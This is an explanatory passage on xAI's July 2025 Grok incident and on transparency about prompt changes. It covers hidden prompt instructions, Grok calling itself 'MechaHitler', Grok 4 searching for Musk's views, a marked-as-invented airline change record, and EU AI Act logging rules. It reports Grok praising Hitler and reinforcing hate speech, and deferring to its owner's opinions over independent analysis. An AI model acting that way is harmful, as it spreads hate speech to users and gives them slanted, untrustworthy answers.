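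The July failure came after Musk complained about Grok's answer that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, although the answer was correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*.

On Sunday, July 6, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. In the May version, xAI had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased (Fortune, 2025) and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character.

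The new lines looked like the obvious cause, but xAI gave a different one. It said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its text, had started adding old instructions to the prompt. This timeline combines xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), with NPR's report and one from TechYes on the removal of the line:

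| Pacific time | What happened | Visible in the repository? |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | xAI added the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. | The code update began adding old instructions | No |
| July 8, morning | xAI noticed the offensive replies | No |
| July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switched off the bot on X | No |
| July 8, evening | The repository showed the "politically incorrect" line as removed | Yes |
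| By July 12 | xAI blamed the old instructions and said it had deleted them | No, xAI explained this in posts on X |

xAI said it had tested the old instructions and found three that caused the behaviour. One said Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Together, according to xAI, they made Grok repeat and reinforce hate speech already in a conversation.

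The software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. Two days earlier, he had named the July 6 lines as his best guess at the cause. His guess was reasonable, but he could only choose among the lines xAI had published. The code update also added the warning about mainstream authority that had been on GitHub in May, so some of the old text was public.

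#### Was xAI's explanation right?

Outsiders can't verify which instructions caused Grok's harmful replies. The published line and the hidden instructions were both active from late Monday until xAI switched off the bot, so their timing doesn't separate their effects. A better test would replay the same posts with the published line alone, the hidden instructions alone, both, and neither. xAI said it ran experiments that removed instructions, but gave no counts of harmful replies.

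Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame the prompt, because small prompt changes don't make other companies' models praise Nazis. xAI said the faulty update was independent of the underlying model. Both could be right, since an instruction can trigger behaviour that better training would have prevented. If so, deleting the instruction removed that trigger but left the model just as likely to respond badly to a similar one.

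### A failure that returned through search

xAI had a further problem with Grok 4, the model it released that week. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" joke and sometimes used that as its answer. The old replies had become source material for new ones. Deleting them from X couldn't remove the jokes and news stories about them elsewhere, so the error had become entrenched in text that xAI didn't control.

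Grok 4 had also responded to "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. By July 15, xAI had added a line requiring "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. In a separate change, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later extended this to cases where the user asked Grok to search.

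These are the best-documented of the Grok corrections. xAI described the failures and their causes in a public post and shared the new wording on GitHub. One published prompt included the reason for its instruction and a note that a fix to the model was coming, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), so a later maintainer can tell when to remove the instruction.

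The rule about outside sources is too broad, though. Someone who asks what Grok did on July 8 needs the news reports that Grok is supposed to distrust under the rule. A narrower rule could have covered the surname question without making Grok a worse source on its own failures.

### Is the repository still up to date?

In November 2025 the repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI inserts before requests from outside developers. This list comes from *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

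xAI's own GitHub page, as it stood in September 2026, dates the last update to the prompt repository to November 18, 2025. The company had updated three other repositories as recently as September 10. It's conceivable that it hadn't changed a Grok prompt for almost ten months, but it had changed them several times in ten days the previous July. A reader shouldn't assume that the published text matches what users receive.

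The gap in the public record covers at least one controversy. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* examined Grok's published safety rules, then two months old. The rules banned help with sexual material involving children, but also included an instruction to "assume good intent" when users requested images of young women. Reporters could find and criticise this wording because xAI had published it. The repository had not been updated by September, so it couldn't show whether xAI ever changed the wording.

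xAI did publish the code of its coding agent in July 2026, including the system prompt, but in a single upload without earlier versions, as Willison noted. Another 2026 post by Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes its chat prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise praises Anthropic for continuing to publish its prompts and lists no progress for xAI. It gives xAI a D for information sharing, but that grade covers ten measures, so it isn't a verdict on the repository alone.

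Willison had suggested in July 2025 that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it releases a new prompt. This would prevent staff from forgetting to publish a change. It would not have exposed the old July instructions unless the system had also published text added by other software.

### What readers can learn from the changes

A record of each prompt's exact wording and date lets people rerun old versions. The New York Times did this through xAI's service for developers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters tested prompts from different dates on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By July 11, the prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination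 still leaned left.

With the May 16 prompt, Grok wouldn't say which side had been more violent since 2016 without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents, which contradicts the statement NPR had called true. If the July change was the fix Musk had promised, the feedback loop replaced a correct answer with a wrong one because the reviewer had misjudged the original. Readers can't see this from a list of text changes unless it includes the complaint behind each change.

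This is also the clearest measurement of drift in any of the cases, and it was possible only because xAI had published its old prompts. Outsiders can compare old and new rules in OpenAI's changelog too, but the Model Spec acts through training, so they can't test an old version just by pasting it into a prompt. The Grok test is also limited, because a question sent through the developer service doesn't pass through all the software behind the bot on X.

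A reader also needs to know which product uses each file. The Decoder reports that xAI restored permission for "politically incorrect" answers on July 15. However, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a line from the prompts updated after the July failure that permits such answers but now requires empirical evidence. The reports may concern different files. Someone who saw the line disappear from one file could easily have concluded that xAI had removed it everywhere.

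The changes alone don't show which answer failed, who approved the repair, or which tests that person saw. LinkedIn's versioned prompts have a similar gap, while Mosaic AI's notes include the original complaint but not the approver. In July, xAI gave some of these details for one failure, but in posts that a reader of the repository might never find.

#### A sample change record

The following record is an illustration. All its details are invented, for an airline assistant that promised refunds after travel.

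| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Change | In the bereavement article, removed the 90-day refund rule and added "Apply before you travel" |
| Live from | March 3, 14:10 |
| Failure | Case 4127, plus 11 similar answers found in the logs |
| Cause | The article contained a rule that the airline had dropped; search and model worked correctly |
| Evidence | Current fare policy, section 4 |
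| Responsibility | Written by a support editor, approved by the head of fares |
| Test of the error | 40 wordings of the question: 34 wrong answers before, none after |
| Test for side effects | 40 questions about applying before travel: all correct before and after |
| Other copies | Corrected the saved reply for agents; French page due March 5 |
| Other text and software | Fingerprints of the full prompt and search settings; model version |
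| Customers | Wrote to all 12 who received the wrong answer |
| Next review | When the fare policy changes, or on September 3 |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. The airline would compute it from the finished prompt, leaving out the customer's question, just before the model receives the prompt. A fingerprint of Grok's prompt would have changed at about 11 p.m. on July 7, 2025, with no matching entry in the repository. This would have shown that the published prompt was incomplete, though not which words were new. An auditor would still have to check that the company reported its fingerprints honestly.

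The test results need some caution too. When a test finds no errors in n independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about

3/n

with 95% confidence. For 40 answers that is 7.5%, so "none after" doesn't mean the problem has gone. If the same answer appears thousands of times a week, the airline should run a larger test or keep monitoring it.

A company may have good reasons not to publish every entry. Naming an employee could expose them to harassment, a complaint may contain private details, and the exact tests for a security fault could help an attacker. The public version could give job titles and summaries while the company keeps the full record for auditors. The wording, reason and date of a change would rarely need to be secret.

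### Logs and feedback loops under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some record-keeping, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. An airline's refund assistant or a general chatbot like Grok would not usually count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organisation using the system. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. The tribunal in the Air Canada case ruled more than a year after the chatbot's reply, so a company that kept its logs for only six months could have lost the evidence by then.

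A log of events also doesn't record why changes were made. It could show that an assistant retrieved an article on March 2, but not why someone rewrote it on March 3. The technical documentation required by Annex IV is closer to the sample record, because it describes relevant changes during the system's lifetime. Providers keep that documentation for the authorities and don't have to publish it.

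Developers of general-purpose models come under separate rules. The Future of Life Institute quotes a measure from the EU's voluntary code of practice under which signatories should include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it may not help a member of the public find out why an answer changed.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops ("possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations"), and must address any such loops with suitable measures. Grok's surname answer shows how such a loop works, although Grok isn't a high-risk system and didn't need to learn anything, because the web it searched already contained the results of its earlier failure.

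These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

#### Does updating a knowledge base count as learning?

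The Act doesn't define "continue to learn". Neither its text nor the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system settle whether adding documents to a retrieval corpus qualifies. Recital 12 of the Act describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities" that let a system change while in use, and the guidelines add that an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs.

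On a narrow reading, a system learns only when its model's weights change, so editing an article or writing a new prompt would not count. On a broader reading, changes to the documents a system searches can also count, because the Act regulates whole systems and those documents are part of the system. On this reading, an assistant like ByteDance's Vigil would be learning if a company used it for a high-risk purpose, because the answers it stores shape its later replies. This is very close to the feedback loop that Article 15(4) describes.

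The broader reading is more persuasive for Vigil than for GOV.UK Chat, where civil servants do the learning and write the guidance, and the assistant only searches it. LinkedIn's weekly prompt rewriting falls between the two, since software chooses the new wording but doesn't retrain the model.

Whether these updates count as learning matters under Article 43(4) as well as Article 15(4). A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and a substantial modification requires a new one. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider might therefore prefer to have its updates classed as learning. Either way, it would need to know which entries in its knowledge base came from the assistant's own answers, and it can start labelling them before anyone settles the legal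 question.
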